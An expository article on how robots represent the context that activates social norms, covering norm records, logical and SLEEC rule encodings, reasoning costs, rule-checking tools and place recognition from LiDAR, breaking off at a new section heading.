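# How robots represent the context that decides which norms apply

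## What does it mean for a norm to be active in a context?

Norm-aware robotics is the study of how robots can follow the social, moral and legal norms of the people they work among. A norm is a community's rule that an action or a state is obligatory, permitted or forbidden under stated conditions. According to *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen et al., 2020), two research programmes have dominated computational work on norms: deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, and work that grew out of multi-agent systems, in which many programs act in a shared world. Few norms hold everywhere and at all times, so a robot that stores many norms still has to work out which of them apply where it is.

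Suppose a family tells its robot never to enter the bathroom while somebody is in there. On an ordinary morning, the robot brings towels, finds the bathroom occupied, and waits until it is free before going in. But if a fire breaks out while a child is in the bathroom, nobody in the family wants the robot to wait.

The family's rule is a norm, and its deontic modality (which of the three things a norm asserts) is forbidden. Whether it applies depends on the context, which is the set of facts about place, people, task, time and danger. Each variable among those facts is a context factor with a set of possible values. The factors that matter here are the room, who is in it and how dangerous the situation is. The norm becomes active when somebody is in the bathroom, which is its activation condition, and stays active until that person leaves, which is its deactivation condition. A robot that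 enters anyway during that time incurs a sanction, perhaps a scolding and a ban from the upper floor. The fire activates a second norm, an obligation to get people out of danger. The robot cannot satisfy both norms, so each needs a priority, a number or an ordering that determines which one prevails. The robot keeps all this in its knowledge base, the store of facts, concepts and rules that its reasoning programs query.

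### The norm as a record

*A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019), a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, represents a norm as a record of eight fields. The right-hand column below fills them in for the bathroom norm with made-up values.

| Field | What it holds | The bathroom norm |
|---|---|---|
| Modality (ν) | Obligatory, permitted or forbidden | Forbidden |
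| States covered (Σ) | The states of the world in which the norm applies | All states of this house |
| Normative context (φₙ) | The states, among those, to which the modality attaches | The robot is in the bathroom |
| Activation condition (φₐ) | What makes the norm active | A person is in the bathroom |
| Deactivation condition (φ_d) | What ends that | No person is in the bathroom |
| Sanction (σ) | A penalty, and a limit on later actions | −50 points; no going upstairs today |
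| Issuing authority (δ) | Who laid the norm down | The parents |
| Priority (π) | A positive whole number | 3 |

The third field is misleadingly named the normative context, since it holds the content of the norm. The activation and deactivation conditions represent the surroundings. In Krishnamoorthy's traffic example, the normative context is a formula for driving north on a one-way highway. Combined with the modality "obligatory", it means that the robot car must drive north there. The thesis uses P for prohibitions and F for permissions, although a reader might expect P to mean "permitted" and F to mean "forbidden".

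The sanction has two parts. The first is a function β that takes a state, an action and the resulting state and returns a negative number, so a worse violation of the same norm can carry a larger penalty. The second restricts what the offender may do afterwards. For example, a driver who commits a moving violation pays a fine and may also lose the licence, which rules out a range of later actions.

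The record gives each norm a single priority number, which is too simple. Krishnamoorthy claims elsewhere in the thesis that the order of importance among norms depends on the environment, and concedes in a footnote that fixed priorities are an assumption to relax later. For example, a household might rank quiet above speed on most evenings but reverse that order when a guest is choking. One number cannot express this change, so the robot needs either several records for the same norm or a priority that it looks up from the context.

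The addressee and the beneficiaries have no fields of their own. The addressee is the agent whom the norm binds, and it appears only as a term inside the formulae. The beneficiaries are everyone who gains or suffers from compliance or violation, such as another driver hit by a speeding car. The thesis also gives each norm a status that changes over the norm's life: activated, violated, contradicted, deactivated or expired, obsolete or revoked. The bathroom norm is activated and deactivated several times a day, but it is revoked only if the parents drop it.

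### Existing, being active, prevailing

A norm can be recorded in a robot's knowledge base without existing in the community. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to perform or not to perform an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community both follow it and demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but taking milk in coffee is only a common taste, because nobody insists that others do the same. Similarly, a family whose members walk in and out of the occupied bathroom has no privacy norm, even if the manufacturer programmed one into the robot. Malle et al. also allow for norms that no community ever had to enforce, so a norm can exist without punishment. The thesis could record such a norm only with an empty sanction.

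Whether the norm is active depends on the situation. When the bathroom is empty, the family still has its privacy norm, but the norm is inactive, so the robot may go in. A competing norm can still override an active one. During the fire, the privacy norm is active, but the robot should break it.

These questions should be kept separate because a wrong answer to each needs a different correction. In the training game that Malle and colleagues designed in 2020, a human teacher corrects a simulated robot's plans, and the mistakes they expect divide in much the same way. A robot that has misjudged its surroundings, perhaps by failing to notice the person in the shower, needs the right name for the context and the features that mark it, and more data on priorities will not help. If a norm is missing from its store, it needs to be told the norm. If it has put two norms in the wrong order, it needs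 to be told which action matters more.

A designer can represent the fire in the knowledge base in two ways. The fire can be part of the privacy norm's deactivation condition, so that the norm lapses when the smoke alarm sounds, or the norm can stay active and the duty to rescue can outrank it. The robot enters in both cases, but in the second it has violated an active norm and can represent that fact, which gives it a reason to announce itself, to leave once the child is safe and to explain afterwards what it did. Malle, Bello and Scheutz regard such explanations as critical when a robot's behaviour surprises someone, and point out that an agent that doesn't represent norms cannot diagnose a conflict between them. The second encoding therefore looks like the better default, though the first suits exceptions that the community already treats as part of the rule.

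### Two kinds of conflict

Krishnamoorthy defines an action-norm conflict as one in which an action of the addressee contradicts one or more active norms. For example, a robot is about to go to the bedroom while a bedroom privacy norm is active, so the action would put it in a room where it may not be. One active norm is enough because it conflicts with the robot's own task rather than with another norm.

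A normative conflict occurs among two or more active norms when one forbids a state that another permits or requires, and the variables in those norms have overlapping values. Krishnamoorthy again uses the example of a bathroom, where one active norm obliges the robot to be there and another forbids it. A ban on vacuuming before nine and a duty to vacuum from eight to ten conflict only from eight to nine, because only that hour falls under both norms.

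The two kinds of conflict also have different remedies. In an action-norm conflict, the robot can look for a next state that is free of conflict. If it finds none, it may be able to curtail the norm, or it may violate the norm and accept the sanction if its utility calculation favors doing so. When one active norm obliges what another forbids, every available option breaks one of them. The thesis adopts what it calls the most common solution, in which the robot complies with the highest-priority norm and violates the conflicting norms below it. Since both definitions cover only active norms, a mistake about activation can hide a real conflict or create a false one before the robot considers priority.

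### Why a fixed list of rules fails

The obvious design, a table with one row for each context listing the norms active in it, quickly becomes impractical to fill in by hand. With ten context factors of four values each, the table has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. A person who filled in one row every ten seconds would need about 2,900 hours. An eleventh factor with four values would quadruple both figures. The family may also change which norms it wants before the table is finished.

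Most of the rows would repeat each other. The bathroom norm depends on one value of the room factor and one value of the occupancy factor, so a single activation condition can replace 4⁸ = 65,536 rows. But short conditions also cause problems, because factors interact. Krishnamoorthy notes that the same task in the same location can activate different norms depending on whether a guest, a stranger or the owner is present. Malle, Rosen and their co-authors describe a nurse's assistant robot that starts with a norm to be quiet in a patient's room. It later learns to answer when the patient asks a question, and to announce itself when it brings medication. These three rules contradict each other only if the robot treats the patient's room as a single context.

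The same chapter reports an experiment on how closely norms depend on the setting. Eighty people looked at pictures of scenes such as a library, a cave and a restaurant, and had a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers then took the ten prescriptions and ten prohibitions that most people had typed for each of the eight scenes. They found that 87.5 per cent of the 80 prescriptions appeared in only one scene, compared with 46 per cent of the 80 prohibitions. Places as different as a cave and a restaurant presumably share fewer norms than a kitchen and a dining room would. Still, the gap suggests that a robot could tie most of its obligations to particular places, while many prohibitions need broader activation conditions.

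### Do surroundings activate norms in people?

Psychologists studied norm activation before roboticists did. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) ran littering experiments in five natural settings and argued that norms affect behaviour when people's attention is on them. Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003) went further in *The Silence of the Library*, arguing that a place can trigger normative behaviour without any conscious decision to follow the norm.

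In their first experiment, 50 students looked at a picture for 30 seconds. One group saw a library and expected to visit it afterwards, a second saw the same library but did not expect to visit, and a third saw a railway station they expected to visit. All then decided as fast as possible whether strings of letters were real words. Those who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "silent" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, against 568 for those who had only looked at the library and 578 for the station group. The groups did not differ reliably on neutral words.

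In the second experiment, 69 students in the same three conditions read ten words aloud into a microphone. Those who expected to visit the library spoke at 83.16 decibels, compared with 84.62 in the library condition without a visit and 84.48 in the station condition. In the third experiment, 42 students who expected to visit either an exclusive restaurant or the station ate a crumbly biscuit in front of a hidden camera. The restaurant group brushed crumbs off the table 1.79 times on average and the station group 0.60 times. Within the restaurant group, students who had been quicker a month earlier to link that restaurant with good manners cleaned up more.

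The library picture affected only people who meant to go to the library. Aarts and Dijksterhuis explain this with the example of someone who walks past the library on the way to the cafeteria and has no reason to lower their voice. If this explanation is right, a robot designer should count the current task as a context factor, as well as the place.

The finding may not be reliable, because the groups were small, the p-values of the main tests were only slightly below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the drop in loudness was less than half the difference between men and women in the same experiment. *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003), a follow-up, examined whether the effect depends on a person's tendency to conform, but it is not an independent check because it shares two authors with the original study.

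The wider literature on social priming, the claim that incidental cues alter behaviour, has held up poorly. Scientific American's *Disputed Results a Fresh Blow for Social Psychology* reported nine failed attempts to reproduce Dijksterhuis's 1998 finding that thinking about professors improved test scores. Replication Index's *Replicability Audit of Ap Dijksterhuis* (2021), a critic's statistical analysis of his 48 most cited articles, found credible evidence in only one. The broadest test, *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. Twelve of the 18 replications with an original author on the team succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was practically zero. The review excludes studies that measure only how readily a word comes to mind,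 so it is relevant to the results on voices and crumbs but hardly to the word-recognition task. It also cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues that reached the opposite conclusion, but argues that corrections for bias are unreliable when a literature is badly biased. The independent replications seem to be better evidence than the meta-analysis, and they leave the behavioural half of the library study with little support.

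Whether norms activate automatically in people matters little for robotics, because a robot only needs people to know what is appropriate where and to say so when asked. There is solid evidence that people can do this. In a pilot survey for the library study, 66 students rated to what extent the people who matter to them think one should be silent in a library, and the mean was 9.02 out of 10.

### What a norm-competent agent needs

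Malle, Bello and Scheutz based their requirements for robots on the properties of human norms. In the robot's planning, prescriptions (their word for obligations) must generate goals, permissions must confirm goals the robot already has, and prohibitions must stop it from pursuing a goal further. Checking every candidate action against every known norm could quickly overwhelm the computer, so they propose that the robot plan mainly from the prescriptions for its current context and ask a person when a goal matches none of them.

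To activate the right norms, a robot must recognise its context, which includes the room, the time of day, the type of event, who is present in which role, and the robot's own role. Malle and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the first, the robot gathers enough features to conclude that it is in, say, a board meeting, and then activates the whole set of norms for board meetings. If it gets the context wrong, the whole set is wrong. In the second, single features, such as someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, activate single norms, and the robot never identifies the context. This assumes that features occur together in the right combinations. Errors do less damage here, but the robot can miss norms that depend on a combination of features. A robot can also use both methods, with a few early norms narrowing down the context and the context then predicting further norms.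 In 2019, Malle and colleagues judged that machines could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as this person in this role doing this in this room. They advised keeping robots to limited domains like a nursing home or a cafeteria.

On their account, each norm has a prevalence and a normative demand. Prevalence is the share of the community that complies. Normative demand is how strongly people insist, on a scale from "it is suggested" to "it is required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". The two usually rise together, but when customs change, demand can stay strong after compliance has begun to fall. The thesis record has a priority and a sanction that could stand in for demand, but nothing for prevalence. Demand is also used to settle conflicts between norms, with the robot picking the action that has the lowest total cost of violation. They suggest that norms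 are organised in memory as a network, with a core of strong or widely shared norms and a periphery of weaker ones, but admit that little is known about how such networks are organised in people.

The last requirement is learning, and they doubt that a robot can learn norms only by watching people. When people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. Common behavior also isn't always a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing is a norm. A robot that watched a classroom without understanding roles would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules. They therefore recommend starting the robot with a set of legal, moral and social norms for its role, which it then revises through instruction, observation, people's approval and disapproval, and its own questions.

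## How can logic state the conditions under which a norm applies?

A norm in logic usually takes the form of a conditional: if the context conditions hold, an action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Propositional logic, the most basic formal logic, builds such conditionals from atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false. It joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). The family's bathroom norm becomes

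*occupied → keep_out*

where *occupied* stands for "a person is in the bathroom" and *keep_out* for "the robot must not enter". Once the robot's sensors supply the fact *occupied*, the rule and the fact together entail *keep_out*. This means that no way of assigning true and false to the atoms makes the rule and the fact true while *keep_out* is false. A program can check this mechanically and pass the result to the robot's planner.

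Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, distinguish atoms whose truth the robot senses, such as *occupied*, from atoms that stand for an obligation on the robot, such as *keep_out*. The logic treats both kinds the same way. Nothing in it connects *keep_out* with *go_in*, so a designer who wants the program to detect a clash between them has to add the formula ¬(*keep_out* ∧ *go_in*).

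### Exceptions

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. If *occupied* is enough to derive *keep_out*, then so is *occupied ∧ fire*. Adding a second rule, *fire → go_in*, does not cancel the first, so when the bathroom is occupied and there is a fire, the robot derives both *keep_out* and *go_in*. If the designer has also stated that the two cannot both hold, the knowledge base contains a contradiction, and a contradiction entails every statement, including every possible obligation.

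One remedy is a longer condition, *occupied ∧ ¬fire → keep_out*. This stays within classical logic, but the rule soon needs further clauses for floods, medical emergencies and a parent who calls the robot in, and each new exception requires editing old rules. The robot must also establish that there is no fire before it can derive the prohibition. If its smoke detector is broken, the robot can establish neither *fire* nor *¬fire*, so it no longer derives the privacy norm and gives no warning.

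With priorities, both rules can stay short and don't need editing. The robot derives both obligations and drops the lower-ranked one. But the ranking requires a procedure in addition to the logic.

A third remedy is a defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds by default but is withdrawn when an exception is found. Logic programming languages usually implement it with negation as failure, which treats "not fire" as true whenever the program cannot prove that there is a fire. The robot therefore derives *keep_out* when it has no report of a fire and withdraws it when the alarm sounds. But if the smoke detector's battery is flat, the robot still derives *keep_out* during a fire.

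### The thesis's language for context

Krishnamoorthy uses logical formulae to describe the surroundings that activate or deactivate a norm. The atoms stand for objects in the household and their attributes, and "and", "or" and "not" combine them. Further operators describe how things unfold over time:

| Operator | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | φ₁ · φ₂ | φ₁ holds, and immediately afterwards φ₂ holds |
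| Hold | Hᵈ s | The atom s stays true for d time units |
| Within | [φ]^[a,b] | φ holds inside the time window from a to b |
| Next | X φ | φ holds in the next state |
| Eventually | F φ | φ holds at some point during the run |
| Always | □ φ | φ holds in every state |
| Until | φ₁ U φ₂ | φ₁ holds until φ₂ does |

An "action operator", written O, links a person to what that person is doing. This O and the F for "eventually" are unrelated to the thesis's letters for obligations and permissions.

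The main example is a conversation between the robot's owner and a guest. With the notation simplified, the formula is

(*owner talks* · *guest talks*) ∨ (*guest talks* · *owner talks*)

The left half of the formula covers an owner who speaks first and a guest who replies, and the right half covers the opposite order. Such a formula can be part of the activation condition for a norm against interrupting. The thesis later splits formulae that recur in many scenarios into separate nodes of its context tree.

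Krishnamoorthy explains the operators only in words. *Time Window Temporal Logic* (Vasile, Aksaray and Belta, 2016) exactly defines concatenation, hold and within for a language that specifies robot tasks, using the same notation and nearly the same wording. Under its definition, concatenation takes the earliest step at which the first part is complete and requires the second part to start at the next step. If the owner talks at step 0 and the guest at step 1, the conversation formula is true. If the owner talks from step 0 to step 2 and the guest answers at step 3, it is false, because the owner's part was already complete at step 0 and the guest was silent at step 1. A short pause between the two speakers also makes it false. A designer could allow for pauses by putting the reply inside a window, as in *owner talks* · [*guest talks*]^[0,5]. Even then, the formula would count an owner on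 the telephone and a guest talking to the cat as a conversation, because it doesn't represent who is talking to whom.

This language is a temporal logic, although the thesis calls it propositional logic in its keywords and its chapter on context. Only the atoms and the first three connectives are propositional. The truth of a propositional formula depends on a single snapshot of the world, while a formula with "hold" or "until" needs a sequence of snapshots. To evaluate the conversation formula, for example, the robot must keep a record of who spoke at which step. "Eventually" and "always" are harder to evaluate because they concern the rest of the run, and a robot that has to decide now whether a norm is active cannot wait for the run to end. The operators with explicit time windows avoid this problem. Vasile and colleagues compute a time bound for every formula in their logic, and by then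 the robot has seen enough to tell whether the formula is true.

Another example in the thesis is incorrect. To express that a person speaks twice within the window from 0 to 5, Krishnamoorthy writes, in effect, [H² *speaking*]^[0,5]. But Vasile and colleagues define the hold operator Hᵈ s as requiring s at every step from t to t + d, so H² *speaking* means speaking at three consecutive steps. The formula is therefore false if someone says one word at step 1 and another at step 4, even though they have spoken twice, and true if someone speaks only once, from step 1 to step 3. The language can express the intended condition by using "eventually" to require that, within the window, the person speaks, later falls silent, and later speaks again. *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) still defines hold in the same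 words and sets its duration at d time steps, which takes d + 1 observations.

### Rules with "unless"

Most people who know a community's norms don't write temporal logic. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for lawyers, ethicists, care workers and other experts to write a robot's norms in structured English, as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. The experts start from principles such as privacy, list what the robot can do, draft a rule, look for conflicts, add exceptions and repeat. A finished rule has a trigger, a response and any number of "unless" clauses, each of which can specify its own response.

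The standard example concerns a care robot in a nursing home. The robot should open the curtains when a resident asks, unless the resident is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and explain why. A second "unless" clause has the robot open the curtains after all if the resident is highly distressed.

Troquard and colleagues translate "φ unless ψ" into logic as ¬ψ → φ. On this reading, "the robot opens the curtains unless the resident is undressed" means only that the robot opens them if the resident is dressed. They reject the stronger reading, "if and only if the resident is dressed", using a test from the philosopher Paul Grice: if a speaker can take back part of what a sentence suggests without contradicting the sentence, that part does not belong to its meaning. For example, one can say that Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, and add that she may attend remotely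 if she is. The phrase "in which case χ" adds a second conditional, ψ → χ.

They then nest the clauses, so that the exception for distress belongs to the exception for undress. Multiplying out the brackets gives three plain implications:

- *ask ∧ dressed → open*
- *ask ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep_closed ∧ explain*
- *ask ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open*

If a calm, undressed resident asks, only the second condition is true, and the robot derives that it must keep the curtains closed and explain. It does not derive *open*, because all three implications can be true while *open* is false. The implications use the long conditions from the first remedy, but a translation procedure produces them, so the experts don't have to write them. The length of the translated rule grows at most with the square of the original's length.

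The choice of logic matters when the robot cannot tell whether a calm resident is dressed. In classical logic, it can derive only that one of the two responses is due, not which one. Troquard and colleagues also give versions of the rule as logic programs with negation as failure, which treat a resident as undressed if no fact about clothing is recorded, so the robot keeps the curtains closed. This default is sensible only because the experts happened to phrase the exception as the absence of clothes. If the knowledge base stored *undressed* instead of *dressed*, the robot would open the curtains when it lacked the same information.

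*Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots' Decision Making Using Datalog* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard) checks the last exception first and works backwards instead of nesting the clauses, so a later exception takes precedence whether or not the earlier ones apply. The two readings agree in every case for the original curtain rule, but they can differ once the paper adds a third exception, which has the robot leave the curtains closed if the resident is in a different room from the window. If a dressed resident asks the robot to open the curtains in another room, the robot refuses when it checks the last exception first. On the nested reading, it opens them, because the resident is dressed and the robot never gets past the first exception.

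De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use the nested reading for a robot that assists diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. One rule has the robot remind a patient who is not ready for a meal. Its exceptions cover, in this order, a patient who is asleep, one who is in REM sleep, and one who is at risk of low blood sugar, for whom the robot should alert the nurse. With nesting, a patient who is awake and at risk gets only the reminder. De Sanctis and colleagues defend the order of a similar rule about exercise as a way of escalating gradually, and leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. A nurse who read the rule in English would probably still expect the robot to send an alert for a patient who is awake and at risk.

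### What the reasoning costs

A robot may have to derive its obligations on a small onboard computer, so researchers have studied how hard the derivation is. The difficulty depends on the language the rules are written in. The table gives the general worst case for each language.

| Language | How it works | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | A solver searches for assignments of true and false that satisfy the formulae | coNP-complete |
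| Answer set programming | A solver computes the sets of facts that the rules jointly support, with "not" as negation as failure | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Prolog | The system works backwards from a question to the facts that would answer it | Undecidable |
| Datalog | Similar rules to Prolog's, but a program cannot construct new objects | Polynomial in the number of facts, for a fixed set of rules |

In a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample proves that the answer is no and can be checked quickly, but every known general method can take time exponential in the number of atoms. Troquard and colleagues proved coNP-completeness for SLEEC rules by showing that the rules can encode any clause of a well-known hard problem. The clause "x or y or z", for example, becomes "if not x then z, unless y, in which case anything goes". The class Σ₂ᵖ probably contains still harder problems. "Undecidable" means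 that no procedure is guaranteed to finish with the right answer for every program. A Prolog program can build ever larger expressions without stopping, which Datalog's restrictions prevent.

These classifications make the problem sound harder than it is for a robot. The hard cases arise when facts are unknown or when one rule's conclusion affects another's condition. If the conditions mention only things the robot senses, the robot knows the value of each, and every response is a simple list of actions, it can just check which rules' conditions are true. Troquard and colleagues ran the curtain rule in answer set programming and in Prolog without difficulty.

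Mirani and colleagues built their Datalog version around this easier problem, keeping sensed facts separate from obligations and leaving out deadlines and delays. On a laptop-class machine with 16 GB of memory, the Datalog engine Soufflé computed the curtain obligations for a million users and ten million rooms in about 12 seconds. Extra rules slowed it far more than extra facts did. In a second test, a software agent had to give money to whichever charity had received the fewest donations, with one "unless" clause for each additional charity. Raising the number of donors from 100 to a million hardly changed the running time, but a run with a thousand charities took nearly 15 minutes. Since a care home has dozens of residents and perhaps a few hundred rules, speed seems unlikely to be the obstacle. The experiment did not time the other three languages, so it does not show that they would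 be too slow for a real home.

The version with many rooms also shows why a robot needs more than propositional atoms, since a single atom *dressed* cannot record who is dressed. Datalog uses predicates with variables, such as *dressed(u)* for a user u, so one rule can cover everybody. But the variable has to refer to the right person. In the rule that Mirani and colleagues tested, u is the person who asks, so if Ana is dressed and asks the robot to open the curtains, it must open them even while Ben is undressing in the same room.

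### Finding faults in the rules

Faults like this one are hard to spot by reading, and much recent work on SLEEC rules goes into tools that search for them. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe two in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a process algebra, a mathematical language for sequences of timed events, and checks them in pairs for conflicts and redundancies. LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole rule set into a form of first-order logic, and can also find rules that fail to prevent a known harm or that block something the robot is there to do. A tool from 2025 adds a language model that helps people understand and repair the faults.

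Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home-care robot whose rules include these two. When the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When it finds a person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if the person does not assent, it must wait at least four minutes before calling. Suppose the user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The alarm rule requires a call by minute three, and the fall rule forbids any call before minute four. SLEEC-TK detects this conflict, and Calinescu and colleagues repair it by shortening the ban to one minute. This makes the rules consistent, but read literally, they can still make the robot wait up to a minute before it reports a fire. In their description of the running robot, the alarm rule takes priority, which seems the better repair.

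LEGOS-SLEEC finds a worse fault in the same rule. The condition "does not assent" covers both refusal and silence, so the rule bans the robot from calling for help when the user is unconscious and needs it most. The repaired rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the user answers.

De Sanctis and colleagues built a tool called SLEEC@run.time that acts while the robot is working. It monitors the context, computes the obligations that follow from the rules, and overrides the robot's planned tasks with them. Each rule can have a scope, such as mealtime or training time, which the translation adds to the rule's first condition. The designer can also list pairs of obligations that must never arise together, such as opening and closing the door. In 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions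 and nine rules, the system always produced the expected obligation and added 76.1 milliseconds on average. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 of those milliseconds, and most of the rest was communication and other software overhead.

The tests supplied the conditions to the system directly, so they show that the software computes what its rules prescribe, but not whether a robot would notice that a patient is tired or in REM sleep. The evidence that these are the right rules is weaker, because the four experts who reviewed them were all computer scientists who had published on SLEEC rules, with no patients or nurses among them.

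Several conditions in these rules are matters of degree. "Highly distressed" has no sharp boundary, and De Sanctis and colleagues have to define "too warm" as 26 °C or above, so a difference of 0.1 °C can change what the robot must do. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes translating SLEEC rules into fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A degree of truth describes how warm a room is, whereas the uncertainty intervals used by other researchers express doubt about whether a norm holds.

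### Norms as graphs

People were already complaining that logic is unreadable to non-specialists before SLEEC rules existed. In *Graphical norms via conceptual graphs*, Croitoru, Oren and colleagues (2012) argue that users of a system with many norms need to see why a norm applies or why somebody has violated it, and that even technical experts struggle to work this out from a long list of formulae. They propose drawing the norms as graphs instead.

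One approach starts from a five-part record much like the one in Krishnamoorthy's thesis, except that it has a separate field for the addressee and none for a priority or a sanction. For example, a garage must repair every car within seven days of its arrival. This norm is abstract until a customer turns up. When a car arrives at Bob's garage on day 12, the system copies the norm and fills in the variables, so Bob must repair this car by day 19. A second car gets its own copy and deadline.

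Permissions serve as exceptions to obligations. If a power failure gives Bob permission to take another week, leaving the car unrepaired on day 20 is not a violation, even though he has missed the original deadline. Another norm can depend on whether the obligation was violated. For example, if the garage has violated it, the repair must be free. To find out whether a customer has to pay, someone must trace the obligation, its deadline, the power failure and the permission, which is hard to do in a page of formulae.

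Croitoru and colleagues draw norms and their conditions as conceptual graphs. Rectangles stand for things, such as a particular car or an unspecified garage, and ovals stand for relations between them, such as "arrives at". Numbered lines show which part each thing plays in a relation. A separate diagram arranges the concepts from general to specific. Because it places "car" under "vehicle", a norm about vehicles also covers cars without a further rule. The drawings translate exactly into first-order logic, so a computer can reason with the same graph the user sees.

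SLEEC rules address the same complaint by using structured English, which is easier to write but still allows the two readings of "unless". A graph with a formal meaning avoids this ambiguity, but people must first learn its notation. Croitoru and colleagues assume that people absorb large amounts of information more easily from pictures, and discuss what more substantial user studies would need to involve.

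## How does a robot get from sensor data to a named context?

A rule like *occupied → keep_out* has no effect until some program in the robot sets *occupied* to true. Sensors don't supply such facts directly. A laser scanner returns a point cloud, a list of positions where the beam hit something. A camera returns a grid of colour values, and a microphone returns a sound wave. But norms refer to guests, private rooms and emergencies, which have no fixed shape, colour or sound. The same man on camera in the hallway may be a guest at dinner time and an intruder at three in the morning.

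Roboticists also disagree about what the program should look for. In *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), Thompson, Candon and Vázquez searched 27,843 robotics articles for the term "social context". Of the 58 that used it prominently, only four defined it. One definition includes the physical setting and people's status and roles, while another includes only the positions and velocities of the other agents. Thompson and colleagues propose defining social context as the attributes of the agents, of their environments and of the associations between them that influence the interaction. This definition can include bystanders. If a robot guides a visitor through an office, the attention of people at their desks is part of the context because it may make the robot and the visitor speak more quietly.

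This definition is better suited to a researcher analysing an interaction than to a robot acting in one, since finding out which attributes have an influence may take an experiment. It also counts a location's social norms as part of the context, whereas a robot that selects norms needs to identify the context before it can select them.

### From a laser scan to a refusal

*An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that covers every step from sensor data to norms. It extends DIARC, an existing architecture that links a robot's programs for language, perception and action. DIARC could already hold a list of forbidden actions, but it forbade them everywhere. Jackson and colleagues added a program that recognises places and a planner that takes norms into account.

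The place recogniser uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that scans in all directions and works in poor light. It divides the scanner's point cloud into small blocks called voxels, computes several types of features for each, and matches the result to places the robot has visited. During training, it learns how much weight to give each type of feature and each voxel. Voxels near the scanner can be more informative because the scanner captures nearby objects in more detail. The recogniser outputs a label such as "corridor". DIARC's goal manager, the program that selects actions, turns the label into the fact *in(corridor)* and sends it to the planner, along with the robot's available actions, the known objects and the goal.

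Jackson and colleagues write a norm as C ⇒ op(x). C stands for the context, x for the states or actions that the norm covers, and op for its deontic modality. The planner turns prohibitions and obligations into constraints on every step k of a plan:

- C ⇒ forbidden(x) becomes: at every step k, ¬(C ∧ x)
- C ⇒ obligated(x) becomes: at every step k, ¬(C ∧ ¬x)

Permissions need no constraint because they rule nothing out. The planner then combines the goal, the actions and the norms into one formula and passes it to a solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds them, they describe a plan that breaks no norm. Otherwise, the planner returns an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of clauses that cannot all be true together but would be compatible if any one of them were removed.

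The validation scenario takes place in a university building with a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom. In each place, a person tells the robot to report the occupants. The robot must first make a noise to get people's attention, then take a picture, and then report. One norm forbids taking pictures in the washroom. The planner returned the three-step plan everywhere except in the washroom, where it returned a core showing that taking a picture is incompatible with being there. The robot can therefore reject the command before acting. If it had checked only its next action, it would have made the noise, since no norm forbids that, and discovered the conflict only afterwards.

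This was a small demonstration. To avoid student gatherings during the pandemic, Jackson and colleagues recorded the point clouds in advance and played them back, and the robot planned its actions without carrying them out. The researchers left the wording of the refusal to future work. The only contexts were places, and people had to write the norms by hand.

The encoding of the norm also has a flaw that did not show up in the scenario. DIARC records every completed action as a fact, and the norm forbids the combination of *did-takepicture* and *in washroom*. Unless something deletes the first fact, a robot that photographs the lab cannot enter the washroom later in the same plan. Obligations have a similar problem. If the robot must greet people in the study room, the constraint requires the greeting to be done by the time the robot arrives, so it would have to greet them from outside.

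### How a wrong label breaks a norm

The place label enters the planner as a fact, and the solver cannot check it. If the recogniser labels the washroom "corridor", the planner returns a plan to photograph the people inside, and this plan satisfies every norm the robot has. With four places, there are twelve ways to mistake one for another. Three of them lead the robot to take a picture in the washroom, and three lead it to refuse needlessly. The other six are harmless because the same norms apply in both places.

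The needless refusals are easier to correct than the wrongly taken pictures. If the robot explains in the corridor that it cannot take pictures in a washroom, the person who gave the command will notice the error. A robot that wrongly takes the picture gives no explanation because the planner found no conflict. A designer who cares more about privacy than about completed reports could have the robot assume that it is in a washroom unless the recogniser is confident that it isn't, but this requires a measure of confidence that the label doesn't include.

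Jackson and colleagues report no accuracy for the recogniser in this building, so we can't tell from the demonstration how often such errors would happen. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could supply labels for many more kinds of scene, but the model's errors would have the same effect as long as the planner receives only a label.

### Two contexts in one room

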